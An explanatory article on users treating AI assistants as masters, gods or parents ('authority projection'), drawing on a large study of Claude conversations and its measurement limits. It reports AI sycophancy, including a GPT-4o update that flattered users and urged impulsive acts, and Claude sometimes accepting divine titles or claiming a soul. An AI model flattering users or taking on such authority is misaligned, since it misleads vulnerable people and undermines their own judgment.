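# Treating AI Assistants as Masters or Superiors: How Common It Is and What Harm It Does

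## What it means to treat an AI as a master or superior

Most people use AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT as tools to answer questions, write text and give advice. A small number treat the assistant as a superior. They call it "Master", "guru" or "Daddy", ask its permission to do everyday things, or tell it that its judgment ranks above their own. Researchers call this authority projection.

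The term comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. In one group of these conversations, users gave Claude titles such as "goddess", "Lord" and "Archangel Michael", asked its permission to do ordinary things ("may I sleep now"), and told it "I belong to you". They accepted its statements about their souls and life purposes without checking them. Some still occasionally reasoned for themselves, while others left major decisions to Claude, including marriage and career changes.

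To protect privacy, no researcher read these conversations. A language model described each one, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model then wrote a summary of each group. The phrases in the summaries are illustrations, not verbatim quotations, so "may I sleep now" may not be any one user's exact words.

### The definition and its four levels

Sharma and colleagues define authority projection as treating the assistant as "an authority figure that offers superior or definitive guidance". A version of Claude rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale.

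| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, with whom the user disagrees freely | "I've decided to go with option B instead" |
| Mild | Now and then as an authority, in a particular field | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgment than the user | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a ruler, parent or god, with the user as subordinate | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

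The severe level is rare, at roughly 1 in 3,900 conversations by Anthropic's count.

The scale measures what users say about rank, not how often they seek advice. The rating model's test is whether the user's statement could be rephrased as "your judgment supersedes mine". Asking for help with twenty decisions does not count without such a statement, and neither does repeatedly asking "Is this okay?" or opening with "you are an expert lawyer", a common trick for getting better answers. By that standard, "may I sleep now" might not have counted without the titles and declarations around it. Repetition and high stakes, such as a medical decision, raise a rating, and regular disagreement with the assistant lowers it.

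Both ends of the scale have a weakness. At the low end, the rating instructions exclude users who merely recognize that the AI knows a field, but include those who defer to it in that field. That distinction is thin in practice, since plenty of people say "you're the expert" to their accountant, so a mild rating is weak evidence that a user is submitting to the AI. At the high end, some users with a severe rating were probably role-playing. The researchers told the model to disregard role-play when it rated dependency or false beliefs, but the instructions for authority projection contain no such exclusion, and one summary of "Master" conversations mentions creative role-play and pet-play.

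### Trust, attachment, dependency and obedience

People can trust an AI's expertise, love it, depend on it or follow its orders without placing it above themselves. The five users in this part are invented.

Marta, a bookkeeper, asks an assistant about a tax rule. She accepts the answer because she has checked the assistant's earlier answers against the official guidance and found them right, and she would reject this one if the guidance disagreed. This is trust in an expert, which rests on a track record, covers one subject and leaves her free to object. Sharma and colleagues call it common and appropriate to treat medical professionals as authority figures.

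Tom tells his assistant every evening that he loves it, but he also argues with it about politics and has never taken its advice. He is attached to it in the study's sense, which is a bond between companions. The researchers told the rating model to exclude deference to an expert from the attachment score. A romance with an AI becomes authority projection only when the user also says something like "You know what's best for me" or starts asking the partner's permission.

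A person is dependent on an assistant if they struggle to cope when it is unavailable. Priya cannot send an email until the program has checked it, and she panics during outages. Heavy use alone would not make her dependent, but this panic does. Yet she thinks poorly of the program's judgment and rejects half its changes.

Karl works in a warehouse where the managers require everyone to follow an AI scheduling program. He carries out every instruction, though he thinks most of them are foolish. He obeys because he wants to keep his job, and he would say so if asked.

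Elena begins every message with "Master" and writes that the assistant is wiser than she is. Yet she has no evidence that it knows anything about her affairs, feels no affection for it, goes weeks without using it and ignores what it tells her to do. She still counts as projecting authority on the study's scale, because the scale is based on her words. Such a rating can therefore overstate the assistant's influence.

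Users often combine these. Some who called Claude "Daddy" or "husband" also wrote that it knew them better than they knew themselves and asked it what to do about their health.

### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues worry that a person who ranks an AI above themselves may be easier to lead astray. They call this harm situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person toward any of these conditions.

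Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe falsely that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there. Or the person might know the facts and sense that the forest matters, but come to rank economic needs above it under pressure from the assistant, without noticing. The value judgment is then no longer their own. Or the person might have the facts right and still want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write a comment for the public consultation. If the comment misstates their position, submitting it conflicts with their values. The definition applies equally to someone who favors the project and is influenced in the other direction.

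Disempowerment concerns outcomes rather than abilities. The person who handed over the public comment could still have written one, while someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they own a GPS device has lost a skill without being disempowered. Deference is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. The researchers consider deference disempowering only if it leads people to false beliefs, values that aren't their own or actions they would disown.

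The researchers use "their own values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, and they hold that each person must discover these for themselves. They allow for moral learning, so they don't consider a user disempowered if the user thinks over an assistant's view and sincerely adopts it. Still, a reader who believes that people should receive their values from a teacher or a scripture will see less to fear in an AI that supplies them.

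### Potential and actualized disempowerment

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person deeply values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to situational disempowerment, whether or not they do. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. The potential exists even when the doctor serves the patient perfectly. In the forest example, it exists as soon as the person asks the assistant to decide whether the forest is worth saving.

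Actualized disempowerment means that the conversation contains signs that the harm occurred. For example, the person might write back that they submitted the comment but did not believe what it said. In the study, such signs included regret ("I should have listened to my own intuition") and actions based on a false belief.

These signs miss many cases, because many people never return to the conversation to complain, and someone who still believes a falsehood has nothing to regret. The researchers therefore treat their counts of actualized disempowerment as a probable lower bound. The signs could also include some cases that aren't disempowerment. A man who regrets sending a message that an AI wrote for him may regret only that it got a cold reply, not that it misrepresented his feelings.

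Authority projection describes where the user ranks the assistant. It doesn't describe what the assistant answered or what the user then did, so it is neither potential nor actualized disempowerment. Someone may call Claude "Master", get accurate information and a question about their own wishes in return, and leave with their beliefs and values intact. Sharma and colleagues count authority projection as an amplifying factor, a condition that may make disempowerment more likely. They reason that people are more inclined to seek guidance from someone they regard as an authority, and to act on it. They rated three other amplifying factors: attachment, dependency and vulnerability, which covers crises, isolation and similar distress.

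The list is not complete. The researchers picked these four factors because they stood out in early analyses and could be detected from a single conversation. In the data, disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor, but this correlation has possible explanations other than the one the researchers propose. A crisis might lead a person both to elevate the assistant and to hand over decisions to it. The same model also rated both the factor and the potential from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both scores.

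### Training on approval, and sycophancy

How an assistant answers a deferential user depends partly on how its developers trained it. They first train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust it using ratings of its answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Developers now also use other material, such as written principles and AI-generated examples, but human approval remains important. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals used to train ChatGPT.

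Training of this kind can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It named a new training signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one likely cause. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

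Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only where the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. The paper examines three collections of human ratings. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, the gap was 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was warranted, which is evidence against the simple explanation that people train assistants to flatter them because they enjoy flattery.

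A weak preference may still have a large effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a preference model can learn the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and further training against that model can then magnify the bias, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy can also come from the prompt, not only from human ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

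Sycophancy and authority projection can easily occur together, even though the assistant defers to the user in the first and the user defers to the assistant in the second. For example, a user who half suspects his wife of lying asks his "Master" for a verdict. A sycophantic assistant agrees with him, and he takes its agreement as a superior's ruling when it has only repeated his own suspicion.

### Older forms of the idea

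People attributed minds to conversational programs long before ChatGPT. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned a user's sentences back into questions, roughly as some psychotherapists do. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) observed that speakers credit a partner that responds this way with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability that they supply themselves. In his sample conversation the user types, "You are like my father in some ways." Psychoanalysts would recognize this as transference, in which a patient redirects feelings about a parent or another important figure toward the therapist.

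ELIZA is weaker evidence that people treat machines as superiors than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum told people to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist (*Contextual Understanding by Computers*, 1967). His best-known story doesn't depend on that instruction. His secretary, who knew ELIZA was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. But she wanted privacy, and nothing in the story suggests she would have done what the program told her. Weizenbaum later took a darker view, writing that even a very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur*, Times Higher Education).

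Automation bias, a term from research on cockpits and other automated workplaces, is closer to deference. It is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation too readily and overlook evidence against it. But a pilot can make that mistake without regarding the instrument as his superior.

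## How often users do it in recorded conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe authority projection in about 1 in 3,900, or roughly 384 in total. With so few cases, small rating errors could change the rate considerably.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from December 12 to 19, 2025. About 62% of the conversations that week used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the rest used the smaller Haiku 4.5 or the larger Opus 4.5.

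Rating every conversation in detail would have taken a lot of computing, so Haiku 4.5 first discarded those with little bearing on disempowerment, mainly coding and factual questions. The researchers instructed it to keep uncertain cases and to look for users who wrote things like "You know better than me", asked permission or apologized for doubting the assistant. It also discarded attempts to misuse Claude, because the researchers didn't think an assistant should empower someone with harmful aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total.

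Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from none to severe on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for the amplifying factors, including authority projection. The machine-written summaries of similar conversations don't affect the rates, but they give some idea of which conversations Opus 4.5 rated severe, including some it should not have.

All the rates are shares of the full 1.5 million conversations, so a conversation that Haiku discarded counts as having no authority projection, even if it contained some.

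### The rates

Authority projection was the rarest of the four amplifying factors. Anthropic states the severe rates below in its summary of the study, and the mild and moderate rates are approximate values from its chart.

| Amplifying factor | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
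| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Conversations with a user in severe distress or crisis were about thirteen times as common as those with a user who submitted to Claude as a superior (severe authority projection). Severe attachment was about three times as common as severe authority projection.

Severe cases of authority projection (the bottom row) are about twice as common as moderate ones, whereas on the other three scales severe cases are the rarest. The rating instructions probably explain the difference. To reach the moderate level, a user has to say repeatedly that the AI's judgment is better than their own, which few people do explicitly. The signs listed for the severe level include titles such as "master" and self-descriptions such as "servant", so a user who adopts that vocabulary can be rated severe without meeting the moderate criteria. If this is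 right, the severe cases are partly a group with a distinctive way of talking, rather than the extreme end of a large group of users who defer heavily.

About 540 conversations, or 1 in 2,800, fall at the moderate or severe level. Around 8,600 fall at the mild level, which is weak evidence of submission.

### What the rate means at scale

To show why rare patterns matter, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 300,000 of those would involve a severely vulnerable user. Severe authority projection, at 1 in 3,900 conversations, would occur in about 25,600 a day.

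The 100 million figure is an assumption, not a count of Claude's traffic. The researchers call it conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. But applying the rate to ChatGPT would mean using a rate from one company's users for another's. The 25,600 figure is mainly useful for showing that something very rare can still happen thousands of times a day.

### How accurate the rating is

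With 384 cases in 1.5 million conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 4,300, so sampling error is a minor problem. A bigger question is whether the rating model classified those 384 conversations correctly.

To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model matched 74% of the person's 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. Authority projection was among the scales with the highest exact agreement.

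This is reasonable evidence that the model applied the scales as intended, but weak support for a precise rate. Only 50 of the ratings concerned authority projection. All the conversations were in English and came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Only one person did the rating, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. Coming within one level is also not hard on a four-level scale, since a model that answered "mild" every time would do so for all but the severe conversations.

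The researchers also added conversations that an earlier version of the rating model had labeled severe. This was sensible, because a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have contained no severe authority projection. But it makes the check a better test of whether the model recognizes severe cases than of how often it labels a conversation severe when it isn't.

When a behavior is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 healthy person in 1,000, then among 10,000 people it would find the one who is sick and also flag about ten who are not.

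If the Claude study wrongly labeled 0.01% of all conversations as severe authority projection, about 150 of its 1,499,397 conversations would be false positives. Only about 234 of the 384 it labeled severe would then be genuine, and the true rate would be about 1 in 6,400.

Such an error rate is easier to reach than it sounds, because Opus 4.5 rated only the 110,233 conversations that Haiku passed on. One mistake in every 735 of those would produce the 150 false alarms, and one in every 287 would account for all 384 severe cases. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out error rates that low. Even with no false alarms in 50 ordinary conversations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Ruling out one mistake in 735 with 95% confidence would take about 2,200 ordinary conversations with no false alarms.

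Some conversations were wrongly flagged. The researchers instructed the classifier to answer "none" when users place themselves above the AI. Yet when they sorted 539 authority projection conversations by role, the second-largest group was conversations in which users made Claude play the servant. They attribute this to the classifier's limits. One group of severe "Master" conversations also includes 15 to 20 with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's replies. There, the assistant seems to be addressing its user, the reverse of what the researchers wanted to count.

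Language may also cause errors. The summaries mention users who called Claude "Sensei", "Maestro" or "Shifu", and one who asked, "may this subordinate ask". In Japanese, Spanish or Chinese, a respectful title for a teacher can be ordinary courtesy. The instructions exclude politeness, but a check in English doesn't test whether the model recognizes it in other languages.

The screening also missed some cases. When the researchers put 5,000 user-rated conversations through both Haiku's screen and Opus's full rating, Haiku discarded 9% of those in which Opus found a moderate or severe amplifying factor. If it discarded the same share of severe authority projection, the true count would be about 422 instead of 384, or 1 in 3,550. But the 9% is for all four factors together and probably reflects mostly vulnerability, which is much more common than the others, so the screening may have been better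 or worse at catching people who call Claude "Master".

The screening probably lowered the count somewhat, while false alarms could have raised it by more. "One conversation in several thousand" is about as exact as the evidence allows, and the researchers say their method shouldn't be read as providing "high-precision estimates". But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole count, since the summaries describe users who call themselves Claude's property and ask whether they may sleep.

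### Conversations are not users

The figure of 1 in 3,900 is a share of conversations, not of people. Someone who starts ten conversations a week with "Master" has ten chances to be in the sample, while someone who keeps a single conversation going for a month has one. The researchers could not link conversations by the same person, so they could not tell whether the 384 conversations came from 384 people or far fewer.

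The share of users who do this can differ greatly from the share of conversations. If 10,000 users each had ten conversations in a week, a rate of 1 in 3,900 would mean that about 26 of the 100,000 conversations showed severe authority projection. If each came from a different person, about 1 user in 385 would have submitted to the AI that week. If all 26 came from three users, the share would be about 1 in 3,300, which is also consistent with the study.

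Estimates of how common a behavior is depend on whether they count users, conversations or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, but only 0.03% of messages did. The rate for users was five times the rate for messages because even attached users mostly type about other things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, so more than a third of the original sample was repeat conversations.

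How many people do this, and for how long, matters more for assessing harm than how many conversations include it. Someone who calls Claude "Master" once, as a joke or out of curiosity, is in a very different position from someone who has asked its permission every day for six months, but each might contribute one severe conversation to a week's sample. Anthropic has said that studying users over time could help it design safeguards for sustained patterns, which a check on individual messages can miss.

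### One company, one week

The study covers a single company's consumer service, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers because assistants respond differently to the same request and attract different users. One assistant may play along with a user who calls it "Master", for example, while another gently declines. About 40% of the conversations in the sample involved software development, where users rarely declare submission to the assistant. The rate might be much higher on a service used mostly for companionship or role-play, and lower for an assistant built into office software.

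Anthropic believes that the patterns are not unique to Claude. That is plausible, since users can call any company's assistant "guru." But it doesn't follow that the behavior is equally common with other assistants.

The sample also covers only one week in December, and Anthropic has since released new models, including Claude Opus 4.7. If an assistant's answers affect whether users keep treating it as a superior, the rate may have changed with them.

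### Whether it is becoming more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not repeat their count on older ones. The company keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the researchers analyzed 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. They used the same rating instructions throughout.

The share of conversations with at least one moderate or severe amplifying factor rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Most of the rise seems to come from vulnerability, which increased far more than the other factors. By November 2025, moderate vulnerability alone appeared in about 4% of the rated conversations. Authority projection also rose, but Sharma and colleagues describe its increase, like those in attachment and dependency, as "more modest but still notable". Saying that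 users were increasingly submitting to AI would therefore overstate the evidence.

The rise in severe authority projection is probably based on a small number of cases. Each full month had just under 43,000 rated conversations. If severe cases were as common in these conversations as in ordinary traffic, there would be about 11 in each full month and one or two in the partial month of November 2025. A few devoted users who often gave thumbs-up ratings could noticeably change a monthly figure. There would be around 245 mild cases a month, which is enough to show a trend, but mild cases reveal the least about submission.

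Even if the rise in the rated conversations is real, users in general may not have changed. People may have begun to rate different kinds of conversations. The share of rated conversations about software fell over the period, while the share about relationships, mental health and other personal subjects grew. This shift could explain only part of the rise, because the combined rates of amplifying factors and disempowerment potential also rose within the high-risk subjects.

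Another possibility is that better models gave users less to complain about. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 100 about their personal lives and 900 about work, and many of the work ratings are complaints about bad code. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the personal share rises from 10% to about 14% without any change in how people talk about their lives. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% of the total in October 2024 to 84% a year later, which fits this explanation but would also fit a simpler one, that users just liked the newer models more.

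Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it. The researchers think this is more plausible than a real rise in distress in the population, which they would not expect to follow such a clear trend. Greater comfort could affect authority projection in a similar way, since a person who had privately thought the assistant wiser than themselves for months might only gradually start to say so.

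New models may also have contributed, since the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because the increase developed over several months and a change caused only by a new model should have appeared almost at once. But they could have contributed indirectly by attracting different users or encouraging existing ones to bring more personal questions. The researchers conclude that several of these causes probably acted together and that they cannot separate them with their data.

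### Counts from other sources

As of December 2026, no other company or research group appears to have published a comparable count of authority projection. OpenAI's figures are the closest from another provider, but they concern attachment, which is a separate factor. In Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of the conversations (roughly 38,000). Anthropic did not report how many of these people placed Claude's judgment above their own.

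*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 68,000 prompts from public collections and 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their own chat histories. But it counted requests for judgments and decisions, which people can make without acting submissively.

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions to allow direct comparisons, so another provider, such as OpenAI or Google, could fairly easily apply them to its own conversations. If the provider tracked users as well as conversations, it could also learn whether severe authority projection comes from a few people who do it habitually or many who do it in passing.

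## The roles users give the AI

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations rated moderate or severe for authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. They found five roles, from most to least common: expert or mentor, subordinate, owner or master, spiritual or divine figure, and parent or partner. The paper's text ranks the roles but gives no percentages.

### The roles that place the AI above the user

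The researchers published summaries of six groups of these conversations but don't state which role each summary belongs to, so the table below matches them by the titles users chose. It leaves out the subordinate role, which none of the summaries describes.

| Role | Titles and self-descriptions | What users ask for | Independent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or mentor | "Sensei", "Maestro", "boss", "Guru" | Direction on careers, retirement, relationships and daily plans | Some; many users object or correct errors |
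| Owner or master | "Master", "mistress", "owner"; "pet", "dog", "servant" | Permission to eat or sleep, commands, punishment, decisions about money and relationships | Little |
| Spiritual or divine figure | "goddess", "Lord", "Eternal One", "Prabhupada" | Channeled messages, spiritual guidance, permission for routine acts | Occasional in some users, absent in others |
| Parent or partner | "Daddy", "Mommy", "husband"; "little one", "your daughter" | Permission, reassurance, guidance on health and daily life | Ranges from constant submission to an occasional request for guidance |

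Some users who give the AI the expert role use extreme language. Users who called Claude "boss" or "Maestro" also told it "your decisions are ORDERS" and "I follow them strictly without contradiction". Yet many users in the same group rejected recommendations or pointed out mistakes. A second group rarely used titles but wrote things like "you know best" and "whatever decision you make I will execute". These users also sometimes argued with the advice.

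In its account of the study, Anthropic lists treating Claude as a mentor as an example of mild authority projection. The 539 conversations exclude mild cases, so they include mentors only where the user went further. For example, the rating instructions count it as moderate when a user says the AI is like a mentor who sees things they can't, and that they need to listen to it more. If the researchers had also sorted the roughly 8,600 mild conversations, the expert role would probably have led by much more, because mild cases mostly involve deference in a particular field.

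Two of the summaries fit the owner role. One has a strong sexual element, with users asking Claude to "discipline", "punish" or "break" them and seeking permission for sexual release, meals and sleep. The other is more devotional, with phrases such as "serving Master is the meaning of my existence" and "useless without Master". Conversations in this second group range from a single use of "Master" to more than 100 exchanges.

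The spiritual titles include both real and fictional figures. Prabhupada was a guru who founded the Hare Krishna movement and died in 1977. "Nyarlathotep" is a god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the phrase "In Your eternal chaos, I place my trust" would suit him well. Some occultists invoke Lovecraft's gods sincerely, but a user who worships one in a chat may be writing horror fiction. Claude sometimes played the role. In a related group of conversations, which the researchers found while studying value judgments, it accepted titles such as "goddess" and "mother" or claimed to have a soul.

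A romance with an AI fits the partner role only if the user also defers to the AI. A 2025 study by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, cited in BU News Service's *Are AI relationships misunderstood?*, reported that 19% of US adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner, but most of them would not meet this condition.

### Inverted authority

In the second most common role, the user is the master and the AI is the servant. Users required Claude to address them by deferential titles and scripted how it should obey them. The researchers call this inverted authority, and the rating model flagged it by mistake.

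The errors probably arose because both relationships use the words "master" and "servant," so the model has to track who is calling whom what. This is harder when the user has written lines for both sides.

Whatever their cause, the errors make the total overstate authority projection. If, for illustration, a fifth of the 539 conversations were inverted, removing them would leave 431, and the rate of moderate or severe cases would fall from about 1 in 2,800 conversations to 1 in 3,500. The researchers also don't report how the inverted cases divide between moderate and severe, so nobody can correct the severe rate of 1 in 3,900.

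A few of these conversations may still belong in the count. A man could insist that Claude call him "my lord", then ask it whether to leave his wife and do as it advises. Claude would be making the decision despite his higher title. The instructions allow for such mixed cases and leave the model to judge whether the user genuinely treats the AI's judgment as superior on important matters.

People commonly rank themselves above an AI assistant. *Servant by default?* (2023) surveyed 729 frequent users of conversational AI, a category that includes Amazon's Alexa. Respondents saw the relationship more as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. The flagged Claude users differ from them mainly in acting out the role more formally, such as by having the assistant call them "Master", which few people do with Alexa.

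Some people who take the dominant part are openly playing a character. BU News Service interviewed one such user, Storm, who plays Vivian, "an idealized version" of herself who takes a dominant, caretaking role with an AI partner called Zeke. She spends at most an hour a day with him and doesn't discuss her real life, so he has little chance to direct it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that inverted authority, where the user dominates the AI, could do harm in another way, by inflating users' sense of their own authority or control, and that it may matter for the welfare of AI systems. They tested neither possibility.

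### Eight groups of conversations

The ranking of the roles is less certain than it might appear from the number 539, because nobody assigned roles to individual conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 coded the machine-written summaries of eight groups of conversations, and the researchers used the size of each group to estimate how common each role was. If a summary mainly described people who called Claude "Master", every conversation in that group counted toward the owner role, including any that didn't fit.

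An average group contains 67 conversations, an eighth of the total, so relabeling one such group would move a role's share by about 12 percentage points. The error bars in the paper's chart don't reflect this, because the researchers calculated them as if the 539 conversations were separate observations. For a role with a 30% share, that method gives a margin of only about 4 points either way.

The labels are also debatable. In the group with the sexual element, users called Claude "Master" and "owner", but also "daddy", "guru" and "Shifu". A coder could reasonably assign that group to the owner, parent or expert role, and the choice might change the ranking. The researchers had many more groups to analyze for the other amplifying factors, including 65 for attachment.

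Readers can't check the second most common role because the researchers published no summary of an inverted group. The researchers also noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the conversations. The titles and phrases are good evidence that all five kinds of relationship occur, but only a very rough guide to how often each does.

### Role-play and sincere submission

A user who types "I submit, Master" may be sincere or role-playing, and the transcript can look identical either way. A sincere user lets the AI decide something in their own life. In role-play, the AI's authority is part of a story that the user can rewrite or end.

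The summary of "Master" conversations groups stray "my master" comments in code with personal decisions about money and relationships, creative role-play, and pet-play, in which a person acts as an animal under an owner's control.

The rating instructions do little to separate role-play from sincere statements. They don't exclude role-play, and they tell the model to rate what the user explicitly says and does, without guessing at the user's mental state. This helps keep the model from reading too much into an enthusiastic message, which is sensible, but it also means the model may treat a declaration made in character as sincere. A user who plays a servant in a story and writes "I cannot live without you Master" could get a severe rating for authority projection, though not for dependency.

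There is a reasonable case for including role-play conversations, because people sometimes use a character to say what they can't say as themselves. While studying vulnerability, the researchers found a group of role-play conversations about trauma in which two users briefly revealed real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. Excluding all role-play would have removed these two users' conversations.

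Anthropic made the opposite choice in an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude. It started with about 4.5 million conversations and first removed those devoted to creating content, including stories and fictional dialogues. The same filter would remove many games from a study of authority projection, along with some real questions put in fictional form. Neither approach measures how many users submit sincerely. The summary reports that more than half of one group of severely attached users explicitly called the relationship real and not role-play, but no such figure exists for users who called Claude "Master".

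Play probably accounts for a good part of the owner and partner roles, judging by research on other services. On Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to fictional characters, about 63% of nearly 1,500 popular chatbots were designed for romantic or intimate interaction, according to NYU's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*. The researchers, Julia Kieserman and Rosanna Bellini, describe the creators as exploring fantasies. Their figure counts chatbots, not conversations, and a romantic character need not be dominant. However, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which analyzed chats donated by users of companion chatbots, includes one in which the user and chatbot played dominant and submissive roles. In another, they played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies.

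Users of general-purpose assistants do the same. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) describes a woman called Ayrin who used ChatGPT's personalization settings to ask it to respond as her boyfriend and to "be dominant, possessive and protective." Ayrin gave the AI its authority and could have deleted the instruction at any time. She still fell in love with the result, so a role can have a real effect on a user even when she wrote it herself.

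Some people who practice dominance and submission with human partners object that the AI version bypasses their practices around consent, according to The Daily Perspective's *The Chatbot Dom* (2026), a brief article based on reporting by Wired. A human partner can agree to limits beforehand and notice when the other person stops enjoying the game. If an AI partner does this less reliably, the play is riskier, but the added risk doesn't mean the user believes the AI knows best.

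### Four hard cases

The people in these cases are invented.

Nadia plays a dominance game with her assistant on Friday nights. She has told it that work and money are off limits and that the word "red" ends the game. When she writes, "Master, may I go to bed?", the model would probably rate this moderate or severe because she uses a title and asks permission, though her limits might lower the rating by suggesting that she keeps her own authority. The better answer is that she isn't projecting authority at all, because she set the rules and the AI commands her only within them. Sharma and colleagues see danger in such arrangements mainly where informed consent or safeguards are missing. Nadia's case would change if she asked outside the game whether to accept a job and treated the reply as an order.

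Mr. Chen, in Chengdu, calls his assistant "Shifu", as he would a taxi driver or a plumber. He might tell a driver "Shifu, turn left here" without meaning to obey him, and Japanese speakers use "Sensei" similarly for teachers and doctors. The right rating for this usage is "none", but the instructions don't mention honorifics in other languages. "Shifu" is usually translated as "master", so a model that translates the word into English could mistake the courtesy for submission. The phrase "may this subordinate ask", from the "Master" summary, may have a similar origin, since it resembles the way officers address their superiors in Chinese historical dramas.

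It is hard to tell how often this happened. "Shifu" appears in the same summary as "property" and "kitten", but a summary combines phrases from many conversations, so the person who wrote "Shifu" may never have written anything submissive.

Dana, who runs a small team, calls the AI that plans her week "boss" but also corrects its errors. Regular disagreement lowers a rating, which suggests "none" or "mild" for her. Yet the researchers' moderate group includes people who used the same title and corrected the AI. The difference may lie in what they corrected. If Dana corrects a date but drops a client because the AI said to, she is still deferring on the more important decision. If she overrules it about the client, she is using "boss" only as a joke.

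Suppose Samuel asks an AI for a blessing. If he wants a text to read at his daughter's wedding, he is using a writing tool, and the authority behind the words is God or his church. If he writes "Do I have your blessing to marry?", he is asking the AI for permission. The instructions list seeking the AI's blessing before acting as a sign of severe authority projection, and all their examples are requests for permission. A model that reacts only to the word "blessing" would misread the request for a wedding text. Even the request for permission is ambiguous if Samuel makes it only once, because people also ask friends for their blessing after they have made up their minds. If he called off the wedding when the AI said no, that would be much stronger evidence that he treats it as an authority.

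In all four cases, the rating is based on the words in the transcript, but the relationship depends on what the person would do if the AI gave an unwelcome answer. Transcripts sometimes show this, as in the instructions' example of a user who is devastated when the AI disagrees and can't act without its approval. They will seldom show it if the assistant mostly agrees with its users.

### Roles on other services

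Other researchers have sorted chatbot roles without looking for hierarchy, and they found authority far less prominent. *Frictionless Love* (2026) classified 8,207 interactions with AI companions, drawn from Reddit, into ten roles. Friend accounted for 36% and romantic partner for 31%. The other roles include philosopher, coach, therapist, caretaker and guardian. Users mostly sought knowledge from philosophers (49% of interactions) and often from coaches (40%), so these roles are the most similar to the expert role on Claude. In every role the AI mainly provided support. Power was most prominent in the guardian role, where it reached only 10%.

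These shares can't be compared directly with the Claude ranking. A friend is an equal, so the Claude study would have filtered out most of the largest category before sorting. People who post about their companions on Reddit may also choose stories that others there like to read. Still, the comparison suggests that users who want a relationship with an AI look for an equal more often than a ruler.

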